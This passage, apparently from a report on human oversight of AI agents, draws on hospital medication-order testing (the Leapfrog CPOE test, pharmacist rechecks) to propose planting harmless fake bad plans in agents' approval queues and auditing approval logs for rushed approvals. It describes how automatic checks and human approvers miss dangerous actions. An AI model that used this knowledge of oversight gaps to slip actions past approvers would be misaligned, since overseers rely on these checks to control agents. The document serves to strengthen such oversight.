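The average system detected eight of the 18, or 44 percent. The best detected 17 and the worst only one. Ninety percent of the systems detected two overlapping blood thinners, but only 40 percent detected a serious overdose for a four-year-old, and 17 percent detected a drug that is dangerous in heart failure. Nearly nine in ten systems let the user override a warning, usually by pressing a function key.

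The Leapfrog Group, a US nonprofit founded by large employers and other purchasers of health care, runs a national test of computerized physician order entry (CPOE). Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020) describe the test in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*. A hospital enters invented patients into its own system, and a clinician orders drugs for them and records every warning. Most of the unsafe orders come from real cases in which a patient was injured or died. The test also includes harmless orders, and Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report too many alerts on them or take longer than six hours. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, report that each hospital gets a slightly different test, which makes it harder to prepare answers in advance.

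In the first round, from 2008 to 2010, Leapfrog Group (2010) found that systems at 214 hospitals missed half of the routine errors and a third of the potentially fatal ones. Nearly all the hospitals did better after they adjusted their systems and took the test again. Later average scores are higher:

| Test | Hospitals | Unsafe orders detected |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania pharmacy systems, 2007 | 30 | 44% |
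| Leapfrog CPOE test, 2009 | 157 | 53.9% |
| Leapfrog CPOE test, 2018 | 1,812 | 65.6% |
| Leapfrog CPOE test, recent years | Almost 3,000 in 2024 | About 75% |

These scores aren't strictly comparable, because different hospitals took part and Leapfrog has since revised the test. Detection also varied widely by type of error. In 2018, systems detected 98 percent of allergy errors but only 33 percent of orders for drugs that the patient's diagnosis made unsafe.

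The results look better in the Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026), which reports that the share of hospitals meeting the group's CPOE standard rose from 66 percent in 2018 to 90 percent in 2025. But according to the group's *Factsheet* (2026), a hospital can meet the standard even if its software misses 40 percent of common, serious errors.

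Local settings can greatly affect how well an automatic check performs. Co and colleagues tested a commercial drug database with all its alerts switched on, and it scored 94 percent. Hospitals using the same database averaged 65.7 percent in 2018. Two of the researchers work for the company that sells the database, and hospitals may have had good reasons to switch off alerts that appeared too often. Still, the gap is a reason for a team to test an agent's automatic check with the team's own settings instead of relying on the developer's score.

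The US Food and Drug Administration commissioned a broader investigation by Schiff, Wright and colleagues, *Computerized Prescriber Order Entry Medication Safety (CPOEMS)*. Its list of obstacles to learning from CPOE errors includes difficulty creating and using test patients and a failure to monitor how alerts behave and how clinicians respond. In a related 2015 study, Schiff's group turned reported errors into test orders and asked typical users to enter them in 13 CPOE systems. The users managed to enter about 80 percent of the orders.

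All these tests measure whether software warns about an order or blocks it. UCSF's software would have received credit for the Septra overdose because it warned both the resident and the pharmacist. An agent's developer can run planted actions through the automatic check in the same way, and should do this first because it takes little effort. The developer also needs a separate test for the human approvers.

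Programs that plant errors for hospital staff are rarer. The US seems to have no national program that tests pharmacists the way Leapfrog tests software. The Dutch monitor is the closest equivalent, and it sends each pharmacy feedback two months after the test. However, the pharmacies know which patients are invented and have a month to answer, so the monitor can't show what a pharmacist would notice on a busy shift. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, the simulation for staff who give drugs, participants completed a median of one of the seven parts of a double check.

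### Planting bad plans in live use

Airports already test baggage screeners during real work. The X-ray software sometimes adds the image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag, then displays a message that it was a test. An approval queue could include planted bad plans in the same way.

A planted plan must be unable to execute. The safest design has no command behind the approval screen, as in Anthropic's study. It is riskier to create a working command with a "test" label and rely on other software to skip it. The approver should learn that the plan was a test immediately after answering, whether they approved or refused it. Otherwise, someone who approved a deletion may carry on as if the folder were gone, and someone who refused it may start investigating an attack. If the planted text replaced a real request, that request must then return to the queue.

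Approvers may learn to recognize the planted plans, especially if they all involve deleting a database or mention a project that nobody has heard of. The catch rate would then rise even if approvers were no better at catching real bad plans. Testers can write new plans based on recent incidents and compare the catch rates for new and reused ones. If approvers catch the reused plans much more often, they have probably learned to recognize them.

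Planted plans also make bad plans more common, which may keep approvers alert. That is useful, but the measured miss rate applies only while the planting continues. Without planted plans in the queue, approvers may well miss a larger share of bad plans.

Suppose 40 approvers each answer 50 requests a day for 20 working days, and one request in 200 is a planted bad plan. The team gets 200 results a month, and each approver sees a planted plan about every four days. If approvers catch 14 percent of the planted plans, the uncertainty is about six percentage points either way, assuming the same correlation of 0.1. With that precision, the team could notice a collapse in performance but couldn't choose between two similar layouts.

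The test isn't precise enough to judge individual approvers either. With five planted plans in a month, an approver who normally catches half of them would miss all five about 3 percent of the time. In a team of 40 such approvers, at least one would probably miss all five in any given month.

A company should tell employees in advance that it will test them and how it will use the results, but not when a test will appear. Secret or cruel tests can damage trust. In December 2020, the web company GoDaddy tested its staff with a fake email promising a holiday bonus, and apologized after they complained. Customers have even more reason to object to false requests in their own work, so a company that sells an agent should plant bad plans only for customers who have agreed to be tested.

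### Reading the routine logs

Between tests, a team can look for signs of trouble in its ordinary approval records, such as very fast approvals. At a normal reading pace, a 100-word request takes about 25 seconds, so a person who approves it in two seconds hasn't read it all. But they may have recognized a routine request or discussed the plan with the agent a minute earlier.

A near-total acceptance rate is just as ambiguous when bad plans are rare. *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control* describes a Chinese center that prepares intravenous drugs, where pharmacists rechecked prescriptions that software had already approved. They flagged 0.24 percent of 39,798 prescriptions under the usual arrangement and 1 percent of 39,810 under a new one, so they accepted at least 99 percent in both cases. Yet if the prescriptions were similar and the flags were correct, pharmacists under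 the usual arrangement missed about three quarters of the faults that the new arrangement would have caught.

An approver may spend no longer on an irreversible deletion than on a spelling correction, or may refuse none of 2,000 requests when colleagues refuse 3 percent of similar ones. These patterns are good evidence of careless checking, but they don't prove that the approver missed a danger, because their queue may have contained no bad plans.

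To find real misses, someone has to examine approved plans with more time and evidence than the approver had. A random sample helps only if it is large. If a sample of 300 approved plans contains no bad ones, as many as about 1 percent of all approved plans could still be bad. To show that the share is below one in 1,000, the team needs a sample of about 3,000 with no bad plans. It is therefore more efficient to review mainly very fast approvals of irreversible actions, plus a smaller random sample of everything else. When the reviewer finds a bad plan, the team can adapt it for the next test.
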